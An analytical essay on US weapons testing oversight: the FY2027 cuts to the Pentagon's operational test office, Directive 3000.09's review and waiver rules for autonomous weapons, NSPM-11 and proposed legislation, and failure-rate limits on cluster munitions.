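The Department of Defense's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) confirms the reported cut of two thirds:

| Test office budget | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested | Change |
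|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | $151.5 million | $101.4 million | −33% |
| Live-fire testing | $108.1 million | $11.0 million | −90% |
| Test activities and analyses | $76.5 million | Nothing | −100% |
| Total | $336.1 million | $112.4 million | −67% |

The request would mostly reduce what the office can spend on planning, checking and analysing tests. It would not remove the money for firing at vehicles or flying drones on a range, because weapon programmes pay for their own required tests. Those tests could therefore go ahead with fewer people able to judge their quality.

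The savings that Hegseth promised have not yet appeared in the office's budget. Congress gave it $336.1 million for 2026, only about 4% less than the $348.7 million in the 2025 accounts, though the office may not have spent all of the 2026 money. The cut of nearly 80% that critics often cite was Hegseth's plan, which Congress did not enact. The 2027 request is $236 million below the 2025 figure, well short of the promised $300 million.

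The request also seems hard to reconcile with the law. In December 2025 Congress told the secretary to request enough money each year for the Director to do the job. Four months later, the Pentagon asked for a third of the previous amount. The Pentagon can reply that a smaller office with fewer programmes needs less, and because the law sets no minimum, the total alone doesn't prove a violation.

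Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November 2026. McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) reported in August that three of the four main committees had revised the Pentagon's overall request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a committee draft on 15 November.

### The case for a smaller office

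Hegseth's defenders have a serious argument that the office duplicates some of the services' work. The army, navy and air force each have their own operational testers, who plan and run most of the trials, while the Director's staff review the plans, watch the trials and reanalyse the results. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the cuts would remove redundancy, return the office to its statutory role and show greater trust in the services.

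Kendall, who later became secretary of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had expanded over the years and that scaling it back "might make some sense". He called the office useful but "burdensome". Greg Zacharias, its former chief scientist and a strong critic of the cuts, accepted that it did many jobs the law did not list, such as looking for new test methods.

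Delay can also lead to deaths, because soldiers have to fight with older equipment while they wait. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability. When Hegseth announced a wider overhaul in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That can be a reasonable trade. If an enemy is already using attack drones, a defence that stops 70% of them this year may save more people than one that stops 90% in 2032.

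But it isn't clear that testing causes most of the delay. Programmes often blame problems that appear in tests, but GAO thinks the cause is often a plan that was too optimistic from the start, and that the tests only reveal this. Skipping them would bring the delivery date forward without making the weapon ready.

The services' testers may not be able to replace the Director's staff either. William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly, because it tells Congress when they don't. He doubted that the Air Force's own test centre had the influence to get faults fixed. The long delay in fixing the Mark 14 torpedo supports his doubt, since the navy office responsible for the weapon also judged complaints about it.

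A smaller office might slow programmes down, because the Director must still approve each major test plan in writing and a few overworked staff could delay that approval. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop warned of such delays and also that the services might take shortcuts. To speed up testing, Congress and the Pentagon could hire more reviewers or let the Director concentrate on the most dangerous weapons.

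Zacharias and another former official suggested another motive for the cuts, which is that Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, might do badly in independent tests. "No testers, no failures," Zacharias said. The timing makes this plausible, but neither offered direct evidence.

The critics seem to have the better case on the size of the cut. Some of the work was probably duplicated, but the Pentagon has not shown that it could remove three quarters of the civilian posts without losing useful checks. Congress also ordered a report on the reorganisation's effects, due within 60 days of passing its 2026 spending law, and the office had not delivered it by May 2026.

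### What the statutes preserved

Hegseth ordered the office to keep what the law required and drop the rest. The office still exists, and its Director must still approve test plans and report to Congress before full production. Section 4171 had not changed by 12 November 2026, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the U.S. Code. The order removed the contractors and the senior deputies, neither of which the law guaranteed. Oversight of smaller and fast-track programmes was also largely optional, which made it vulnerable to cuts when staff became scarce.

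Section 139 said long before 2025 that the Director shall have "sufficient professional staff", but this duty was too vague to prevent the cuts. It is easy to tell whether a report has reached Congress, but people can argue indefinitely about how many staff are sufficient. A rule setting a minimum number of reviewers for each major programme would be cruder but harder for an official to ignore.

The annual reports had a similar weakness. In 2021 the office prepared a restricted version of its report alongside a public one. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs raising transparency concerns* (2021) described fears that the public would learn less. The next year, Congress required that lawmakers also get a version with no limits on sharing whenever the report to Congress is restricted. The office kept producing reports, and its website listed one for 2025.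 According to POGO, the office removed the public links to reports going back 25 years on 30 July 2026. POGO has put copies online.

A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is a real concern, since a computer can search 25 years of reports for patterns much faster than a person. The office had also taken its reports offline after the attacks of September 2001. Tom Christie, its director at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work", though he favoured putting them back. Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always meant the public to see the reports. But section 139 requires the Director to send Congress an unrestricted version and doesn't mention a website.

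Congress has repeatedly fixed weaknesses in the system. In 1993 it deleted a sentence saying that the Director reports to the secretary personally, but a year later it restored direct access in different words. It set the annual report to expire in January 2021, postponed that date twice and then removed it. In a December 2025 defence law, it added the duty to request enough money and allowed the office to use outside research centres again. But the same law requires the Director to ensure that testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system, and an official who puts speed first could use that clause to press for shorter tests.

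This is good evidence that a legal duty to test can survive a leader who wants less testing. It is weaker evidence that such duties outlast prohibitions, because Congress could have protected a ban in the same way. A staff cut might also weaken a ban less, if inspectors could spot a forbidden weapon without analysing hundreds of trials, whereas the test law depends much more on skilled people. The Director can satisfy section 4171 by signing a plan after an afternoon's reading or a month of checking, and an office with a third of its former civilian posts will probably have to rely on the shorter review more often.

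## The Pentagon's autonomy directive, its waivers and attempts to put it into law

The operational test law applies mostly to major programmes, so a cheap attack drone can fall outside it. Directive 3000.09 covers many more weapons. It applies to armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, regardless of cost or how the military buys them, with a few exclusions such as mines and cyber weapons. But it is only a policy, so the department's leaders can rewrite it, and President Trump told them to do so in June 2026.

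The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive. Just Security described the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text was public by early December, though the Pentagon may have written one without releasing it. The latest public version is the one Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved in January 2023.

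### What the 2023 text requires

The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also allows weapons that attack without further human action, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack. A commander can exercise the judgment beforehand, by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target and then deciding to launch. The directive sets no minimum amount of judgment, so a weapon could comply whether or not anyone monitors it after launch.

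Every weapon the directive covers must go through verification, validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing. The tests must include an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and analysts must look for unanticipated behaviour. These requirements apply on every purchasing route, whether or not DOT&E oversees the programme, and the directive's definition of fielding includes prototypes that troops use in operations. On paper, this closes the two largest gaps in the operational test law, which are small programmes and fast-track ones, but if a programme is not on DOT&E's list, the service that wants the weapon also judges the tests.

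All this testing is meant to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. The directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, but it tells the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The directive itself contains no such thresholds. Publishing them would turn it into a full test requirement.

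The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match what its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. This is one of the easier clauses to test, because engineers can send 100 drones towards the edge of their permitted area and count how many turn back.

The directive also requires further testing of changes made after the initial operational test, to check that critical safety features still work. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a new mode for following moving vehicles, DOT&E can order tests of that state or of the whole weapon. The service must also monitor whether changes in the weapon or its surroundings, such as an enemy starting to disguise its lorries, call for more testing.

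### One drone's path through the review

Suppose the army wants a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. Its crew launch it over a square ten kilometres on each side. For 40 minutes it searches for mobile rocket launchers, and it attacks the first one it recognises without human approval.

The directive includes a flowchart to show whether a weapon needs senior review. It asks four things about the drone:

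1. Does an earlier approval cover it, or will the army use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? No. The crew have chosen a type of vehicle, and the directive says that a type of target is not a "specific target group".
2. Does it defend a base or vehicle with people in it against a sudden or massed attack, under an operator's supervision? No, because it goes out looking for targets.
3. Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under an operator's supervision? No.
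4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a radio? No, because it carries a warhead.

If the answer to any of these questions were yes, the drone would go through the ordinary purchasing process. Since every answer is no, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. A working group that includes lawyers and testers supports them.

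At this stage the officials check the design and the plans. The army would have to explain what the drone does if it finds no launcher in 40 minutes, and how it accounts for the risk to a bus parked beside a launcher. The army would also need a test plan, a preliminary legal review and a plan for following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

After development and testing, the drone needs a second approval before troops can use it. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research among the officials who give it. The directive requires them to verify that testing has assessed the drone's reliability under realistic conditions, but it sets no maximum error rate. If the drone dived at an ordinary lorry six times in 200 trial attacks, the directive wouldn't settle whether that was too many. It is a little stricter on two other points, because the army must have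 demonstrated that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the drone and that engineers can reprogram it quickly.

If the officials refuse approval, the flowchart ends with "Do not develop or field the system." This gives them more power than the Director has under the operational test law, which lets full production go ahead after an unfavourable report. But two of the three officials at each stage are the secretary's own subordinates, and the directive doesn't require them to send Congress their findings. They may find it hard to refuse a weapon that the secretary has already promised to the troops.

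Approval covers the drone only roughly as officials reviewed it. If the army later adds radar vans to the drone's targets, or moves it from open desert to towns, the change is probably substantial and the drone would need both approvals again. A software patch that keeps it within the approved limits would need new tests but no new review. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so a programme office could try to avoid another review by describing a large change as a small one.

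### Exemptions and waivers

The exemption for defensive weapons covers the sort of system that has already killed friendly pilots. A Patriot battery that protects a base in automatic mode, with an operator able to stop it, seems to fit the description. The exemption applies only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people, but aircraft count as equipment even when they have crews, as the ones that Patriots shot down in 2003 did. The exemption is there for a good reason, because people on a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and the testing rules still apply. Even so, the review focuses more on weapons that nobody has used yet than on a kind with a known record of fatal mistakes.

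The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels was new in 2023. The older exemption covers only local defence against urgent or massed attacks, but the new one has no such condition. A gun on an uncrewed autonomous boat could therefore be exempt from senior review if a remote operator supervised it and it fired only to protect the boat, even though there would be no one aboard to protect and a mistake could kill a fishing crew.

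Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too. A manufacturer can't avoid review of an autonomous weapon by adding a mode in which the operator picks each target, because a weapon with both modes still needs approval. But the exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. If a drone has software to choose its own targets but the army says it will never switch that software on, the army can plausibly call the drone semi-autonomous. The directive tells commanders to get approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that would require review, but this may be hard to enforce when the modification only involves changing a setting on a tablet.

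The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of three under secretaries or the vice chairman. The directive doesn't define urgency or give waivers an expiry date. A waiver removes the two approvals and their checklists, but not the duty to test, which is in a different part of the directive. Before soldiers launched a drone under a waiver, no senior official would have to confirm that it had been tested.

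There appears to be no public count of how many weapons have gone through senior review, been refused or received a waiver, which makes it very hard to judge how well the directive limits autonomous weapons. If officials have approved, say, 20 weapons and refused five, the review is stopping some weapons. If they have reviewed almost none, programmes may be staying within the exemptions, possibly because the directive discourages risky designs or because programmes are good at describing their weapons as semi-autonomous. The directive calls for programmes to document each claim that a weapon is exempt, so the Pentagon should have records that could settle this.

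Demand for reviews will probably grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command, which would unite its scattered drone efforts, to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### Which sentences survived from 2012 to 2023

Every clause in the two published versions of the directive has the same legal rank, so deleting an ethical standard, a test rule or a flat prohibition would take the same signature. This allows a kind of comparison that is missing elsewhere. The table compares the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), including minor edits from 2017, with the 2023 version and with NSPM-11, which the next update must follow.

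| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same words | Commanders stay accountable, with no mention of human judgement |
| Aim of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do | To assure reliability and other qualities |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints | None specific to weapons |
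| Changes after testing | Retest, including a regression test | Retest, with more left to DOT&E's direction | Standard test methods, due in October 2026 |
| Lost communications | Some weapons may not choose new targets | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Waiver of legal review | Ruled out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2020 ethical principles | Not yet written | Binding on AI in weapons | Not mentioned |

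The revised directive kept the clause on human judgement almost word for word and kept the duty to test realistically, but it dropped the rule on lost communications. That rule required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be unable to choose new targets on their own if the radio link failed. It was the closest the 2012 text came to a prohibition, because a drone that chose new targets after losing contact would have broken the rule however accurately it chose them.

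The revisers may have thought the rule unnecessary because of the general duty to end an attack or get an operator's input. But that duty is looser, because it depends on the commander's intent, and a commander could intend the drone to carry on alone. Hostility to ethics probably doesn't explain the change, since the same revision added the ethical principles. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz, whose office led the rewrite, called it "not a major policy change". The text grew from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits.

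One deleted sentence is weak evidence that a flat rule is easier to remove than a test rule. It gives even less support to the idea that technical wording lasts longer than ethical wording, because the phrase about human judgement survived along with the test clauses. That phrase may have lasted because it is flexible. A leader who wants a particular weapon can usually argue that its level of human judgement is appropriate, and so has little reason to delete the requirement.

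Some of the surviving test clauses also became weaker. Changing "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" is more realistic, since no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon works, but the standard now depends on who has to be confident. The 2012 text required tests for every new operating state, whereas the 2023 text requires them "as directed by the DOT&E". This was a reasonable way to avoid pointless tests when DOT&E had plenty of staff, but after Hegseth's cuts the office may have too few people to decide which changes need testing.

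Other changes made the directive stricter. The 2012 version required weapons to "seek" more input from an operator before continuing an attack outside the set limits, while the 2023 version requires them to "obtain" it. A drone that requests input over a jammed radio would meet the first requirement but not the second. The 2023 version also requires that the relevant staff be able to audit and understand the technology.

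The 2012 text did not let a waiver cover the legal review, and the 2023 text dropped this exception. The effect is probably small, because a separate paragraph that the waiver doesn't cover still requires the services to review the legality of every autonomous weapon. However, after a waiver, the top officials no longer have to confirm that the review took place.

### The 2020 ethical principles

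The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the 2023 directive reproduces them. AI must be *responsible*, meaning that people use judgement and remain answerable for it, and *equitable*, meaning that the department tries to minimise unintended bias. It must be *traceable*, meaning that relevant staff understand how it works. It must be *reliable*, meaning that it has well-defined uses and is tested for them throughout its life. It must also be *governable*, meaning that it can detect unintended consequences and that people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

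At least two of these ethical principles read much like engineering requirements. Under the directive, officials must also write "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice. If officials had finished this work, the difference between an ethical limit and a test requirement would matter less, because a weapon that violated an ethical principle could fail its tests.

The Defense Department is well behind schedule on the responsible AI plan it published in 2022. GAO found that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The 35 completed tasks are about 55% of the total, slightly below the department's target for fiscal 2024 and far below its 76% target for fiscal 2025. The division that supports this work had filled only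 three of its ten posts in February 2026, and the main working-level council had gone months without meeting.

GAO also found that the department counted finished tasks but did not measure whether it was putting responsible AI into practice. An office could complete a task by publishing a checklist that no weapon programme used. Eisner (2026), writing about the same GAO report in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, says officials acknowledged that they did not always follow the guidelines closely. Some of the projects GAO surveyed were for recognising targets.

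On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued three memoranda setting out what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls an "AI-first" agenda, to be pursued at wartime speed. One of them, a strategy, redefined responsible AI largely as AI free from ideological bias and from suppliers' restrictions on lawful uses. The strategy apparently left the 2020 principles in place, since the directive still cites them and GAO was still auditing the plan to carry them out.

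The strategy may matter more for waivers. It described slow testing and certification as obstacles to fielding AI, and it let officials waive requirements that do not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is one of those requirements. It isn't clear whether anyone has used this power on an autonomous weapon, or whether it could replace the directive's own waiver process. But it shows how easy a test rule is to set aside when it exists only as policy, since Hegseth could argue that testing was slow without having to argue that it was wrong.

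The principles are therefore a better example of a moral limit that lost its staff and priority while its text stayed in force than of one that new leaders repealed. DOT&E, whose duties were technical, went through something similar after May 2025, so technical wording doesn't seem to protect an office from cuts.

### What NSPM-11 asks for

The president's memorandum defines the qualities AI should have. It defines reliability in the usual way, as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it as needed. The memorandum adds steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues set objectives.

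These definitions can distinguish between weapons that perform equally well on a test range. Suppose two drones each identify 98% of tanks correctly in clear weather. In fog, which neither was built for, the first drone's accuracy falls to 90% and the second's to 40%. They are equally reliable in the conditions their makers specified, but the first is more robust. The second may still be controllable if its crew can see that it is making mistakes and call it back.

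NSPM-11 doesn't specify how reliable, robust or controllable a system must be. Its definition of controllability is also looser than the Pentagon directive's description of an operator-supervised weapon, whose operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Under NSPM-11, a crew could arguably claim to control a drone even if they learned of its mistake only after the damage was done and corrected its software later that day.

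The memorandum also tells agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. It calls for "rigorous" security and testing measures, and for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. The Pentagon can have both speed and rigorous testing if it pays for more testers and better simulators. If it doesn't, someone will have to decide which barriers are unnecessary, and a test that delays a weapon for six months is an obvious candidate.

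NSPM-11 says that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for civil liberties and legal obligations, and that the updated directive must ensure AI systems respect the chain of command. It doesn't repeat the directive's phrase about human judgement or mention the 2020 principles. The emphasis shifts from whether people can exercise judgement over an attack to whether someone is answerable for it. This fits the prediction that reliability would appeal to leaders who care less about the older ethical language. But the memorandum doesn't forbid that language, and the updated directive could still contain it.

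The memorandum also shows that the administration can write a strict waiver. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct has repeatedly conflicted with its policies, which seems to be partly a response to the dispute with Anthropic. An agency can make an exception for up to a year, and must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The directive sets neither condition for waiving an autonomous weapon's review.

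Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the update would affect safety. Gallego (2026) begins with the risk of friendly fire, and asks whether an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident. Such an accident could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego also asks about harm to civilians, but much of the letter would make sense to an official who cared only about American troops and military power. Supporters of the reliability argument expect people to defend a limit this way under a hostile administration. Gallego gave Hegseth until 26 June to reply, but senators can't compel an answer by letter.

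### Congress begins to write parts of it into law

Congress has so far mainly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The Pentagon already had to notify Congress of changes to the directive, and the defence act for fiscal 2025 also requires it to report on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act adds a duty to notify Congress of waivers. The Institute for Law & AI lists this among the act's notable provisions on AI.

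None of these laws requires a weapon to pass a test or forbids a waiver, but they make waivers politically riskier for the official who signs them. Before section 1061, a deputy secretary could let a drone skip senior review without Congress learning of it. The notice lets the defence committees ask why the need was urgent and why it is still urgent two years later. This works only if members read the notices, which the public may never see, and care about the answers.

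Two proposals from June 2026 would go further. The more demanding is Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or HALO Act, which would write a version of the senior review into law. It would cover autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones that use AI to recommend or rank targets, with some exceptions. This moves partway towards CSIS's position that targeting software should be regulated as a weapon system in its own right.

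The bill would replace "appropriate levels of human judgment" with a stronger standard that requires a named commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets and what their operators did, in enough detail for investigators to check whether an attack complied. The bill would also require the Pentagon to follow its ethical principles as they stood on 1 January 2025. A defence secretary could revise the principles, but would have to publish the changes 30 days in advance, and weapons would remain subject to the January 2025 version.

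The HALO Act would bring back the 2012 rule on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons. This could conflict with one of the main reasons for building them, which is that they keep working when the enemy jams the radio. If a drone that hunts rocket launchers lost its link, the bill would bar it from choosing targets that a human operator had not already selected. The army could argue that the crew selected rocket launchers as a type before launching the drone, and an opponent could reply that nobody selected the particular launcher it attacked. Lawyers would have to settle whether the rule prohibits such an attack, even though this seems to be the case it was designed for.

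Schiff's bill went to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June. Liang described the committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 in July. It is less ambitious than Schiff's bill but has a better chance of becoming law, because Congress passes a defence act almost every year. The draft would put the directive's review process into statute, add test criteria, and create a repository of incidents involving autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon would have to report such incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress. The draft also requires human judgement but doesn't specify what that involves.

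A repository of incident reports could reveal problems that testing alone would miss. If 5,000 drones fly in exercises and operations for a year, their operators will meet conditions that no test range includes. With a shared record, testers could see, for example, that three units had reported the same mistake in snow. Operators and testers had seen the danger of the Patriot's identification fault, but nobody made the army act on it. A repository that Congress could read might have made the danger harder to ignore, provided that units reported incidents honestly and without fear of punishment.

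Putting the whole directive into law carries risks. Its definitions already cause disputes, and Congress can be slow to correct a statute. A definition written in 2026 might exclude the most worrying weapons of 2030 or cover harmless ones. NSPM-11 addresses this by ordering a yearly review of the directive, which is sensible for a fast-moving technology but also gives each new set of leaders a regular chance to loosen it. As a workable compromise, Congress could write into law the parts that don't depend on technology, such as independent testing, notice of waivers and a time limit on them, and leave the technical standards to the Pentagon.

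Support for these provisions also mixes ethical and technical arguments. The provisions are partly about testing and incident reports, but Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of them, gave a moral reason for supporting them in a statement that NOTUS quoted: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Moral concern is thus helping to move test requirements into law, where they would be harder to remove, although the argument for such requirements assumes that they can survive without moral support.

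### The ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons

The committee's draft treats nuclear weapons differently. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, regardless of test results. A test requirement would make little sense here because nobody could run enough realistic trials to show that a system would almost never start a nuclear war by mistake. Even one failure in a million decisions might be far too many.

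The ban also has unusually wide support. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Military leaders have little to gain from giving up that decision, whereas a drone that can choose its own targets would help them in battle. So if the ban becomes law and lasts 30 years, that will be weak evidence about how long a ban on autonomous drones would last. A fairer test would come if a future president wanted an automatic response because enemy missiles could arrive before anyone had time to decide.

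Even this ban would need careful wording. The president could receive an AI analysis of radar and satellite data indicating that an attack is almost certainly under way, with ten minutes left to respond. The ban as described would not clearly apply, because the president would still make the decision, but the warning might largely determine the outcome. Requiring both a human launch decision and strict testing of the warning software would cover more of the danger than either requirement alone.

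There was no sign by early December 2026 that the HALO Act or the committee's provisions had become law.

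## Limits written as failure rates: cluster munitions, landmines and nuclear weapons

Directive 3000.09 contains no error rate, so its history can't show what leaders do when a required error rate blocks a weapon they want. Limits on cluster munitions, landmines and nuclear weapons did contain failure rates. Many countries also agreed to a complete ban on cluster munitions and landmines.

### The 1% rule for cluster munitions

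A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing, and these duds can kill people who disturb them decades later. The Red Cross estimates that the Vietnam-era bombing of Laos left at least 9 million duds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024).

On 30 May 2008 a group of governments led by Norway agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons. The United States stayed out of the talks, and a State Department official said that month that Washington would rather pursue "technological fixes" than a ban. Three weeks after the agreement, the Pentagon adopted a policy that relied on such fixes. Under the policy, US forces would be allowed after 2018 to use only cluster munitions that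 left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, and nobody could waive the requirement.

The rule affected purchases almost immediately. In December 2008 the army decided to stop buying a rocket warhead whose bomblets failed up to 5% of the time, and it later bought alternative warheads. But the limit on use was not due to take effect for ten years, and the Pentagon spent too little on replacements in the meantime. Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) explains that the policy would have removed all but a tiny fraction of US cluster munitions from the active stockpile.

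The policy banned waivers, but that did not stop Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan from replacing it entirely on 30 November 2017, 13 months before the limit was due to take effect. The new policy has no deadline and lets combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in each region, use the old munitions in extreme situations until the Pentagon has enough better ones. A spokesman told Inside Defense that giving up the current stocks would have created a "critical capability gap" (*DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*).

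In CSBA's *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, Ryan Boone argued that the new policy mostly kept the 1% standard and allowed time to develop weapons that met it. The 1% rule never took effect as a limit on use, but his argument is fair for purchases, since the Pentagon still promised to buy only cluster munitions that met the standard or had "advanced features" to reduce the risk from duds. The second option is looser because the policy attaches no failure rate to it.

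According to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026), the 2017 policy was still the latest in March 2026. The group also cites reports that the Pentagon had agreed to buy at least $210 million of new cluster munitions from an Israeli state-owned company. If the shells meet the 1% standard, the purchase complies with even the original 2008 rule.

### The same figure in export law

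Congress wrote the 1% limit into law. Since December 2009, spending laws have barred exports of cluster munitions that leave more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". The recipient must also agree not to use them where civilians are known to be present.

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine cluster shells with a stated dud rate of up to 2.35%. Secretary of State Antony Blinken invoked a section of the Foreign Assistance Act rather than ask Congress to change the law. That section allows aid regardless of other laws when the president considers it important to US security. A week after the announcement, the House voted 276 to 147 against an amendment to stop the transfers. The administration used the same section for more transfers in 2024.

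The 1% condition therefore stayed in law while the government repeatedly set it aside. Using the override still required a written justification to Congress, and Ukraine promised not to fire the shells into populated urban areas and to record where it used them. But the same section could have overridden a complete export ban just as easily, so this episode is evidence about escape clauses and doesn't show whether numerical limits last longer than bans.

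A larger transfer may have followed. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) reported in August that Türkiye had asked for US permission to pass on weapons it had held for decades. Military Periscope's *Turkey Plans Heavy Artillery and Missile Transfer to Ukraine* (2026) lists 47,000 artillery shells of a type that holds 180 bomblets, or about 8.5 million bomblets in total. Past US tests of that type found dud rates of 2.3% to 3.3%. At those rates, firing all the shells would leave between 195,000 and 279,000 duds, even if the bomblets had not deteriorated in storage.

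### Dud rates on the test range and in the field

Manufacturers have claimed dud rates of 2% to 5% for cluster munitions in US stocks, according to the Congressional Research Service, while clearance specialists have often reported 10% to 30%. If an army fired 10,000 shells with 88 bomblets each, a dud rate of 1% would leave 8,800 duds, 2.35% would leave about 20,700, and 10% would leave 88,000.

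Part of the gap comes from the conditions, because bomblets fail more often when they land in mud, catch in trees or have aged in storage. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) describes why the bomblets in one US rocket failed. A ribbon on each bomblet had to shake a screw loose as it fell, and the bomblet then had to hit the ground at an angle of about 65 to 90 degrees. About half of the duds that testers examined had a screw that was still too tight, and about a fifth had landed at the wrong angle. Engineers thought wind and uneven ground caused some of the bad landings, so a test on a calm day over flat ground could understate the failure rate.

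Dud rates estimated from clearance work may be too high, because clearance teams work where there are many duds and often don't know how many bomblets an army fired. Armies could find the true rate by recording how many bomblets they fired and how many failed to explode, but the US Army kept no data on dud rates in the 1991 Gulf War.

The army did test samples from each production batch before accepting it. Artillery shells had to have a dud rate of no more than 5%, and the army waived this limit for only four of 1,649 batches. For the rockets, 5% was only a goal. More than half of the 133 rocket batches in stock in August 1990 missed it, and rates in the batches available for the war ranged from 2% to 23%. A full launcher load of 12 rockets carried 7,728 bomblets, so at those rates it could leave 154 to 1,777 duds.

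This comparison suggests that a binding number works much better than a goal. But testers heated or cooled some of the rockets to extreme temperatures and fired the artillery shells at room temperature, so part of the difference may come from the test conditions. The 23% figure came from rockets chilled to -25°F, far colder than an Iraqi battlefield.

The army's reason for neglecting the rockets' duds also bears on how far self-interest protects a safety limit. Engineers told GAO that the army had expected to use the rockets to defend Europe against a Soviet attack, when its soldiers would not need to cross the ground the rockets had hit. Although half of the batches made from 1984 to 1989 missed the goal, the army did not investigate until December 1989. In the Gulf War, US troops advanced over such ground, and US bomblets killed at least 25 of them. The army then introduced new training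 and withdrew more of the worst batches, but it left many other bad batches in stock because replacing them would have cost too much.

### How well the cluster munition ban has lasted

The Convention had 112 members in 2026, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the German summary of a yearly report by campaigners. No member has been reported to have used cluster munitions since governments agreed on the text in 2008. Forty-two members have destroyed all the stocks they had declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. This is a much better record than that of the 1% rule, which left the old US stocks in service.

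But governments choose whether to join, and those that expected to need the weapons mostly stayed out. Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Myanmar and Thailand have used cluster munitions recently, and none is a member. The 18 countries that still make the weapons, or reserve the right to, are also outside the treaty. At least part of the Convention's good record is therefore due to which countries joined.

Lithuania is the only member to have left the cluster munitions treaty. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The defence minister argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led Lithuania to see the ban as a greater risk to its defence, and the treaty allowed it to leave on six months' notice. In a statement accompanying the Cluster Munition Monitor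 (2025), campaigners warned of a "wider domino effect".

The ban also has gaps among the countries that remain members. The US sent cluster munitions to Ukraine through Germany, a member. Handicap International reports that the planned Turkish transfer would involve a private company in Bulgaria, another member. Only about half of the members regularly file the yearly reports the treaty requires.

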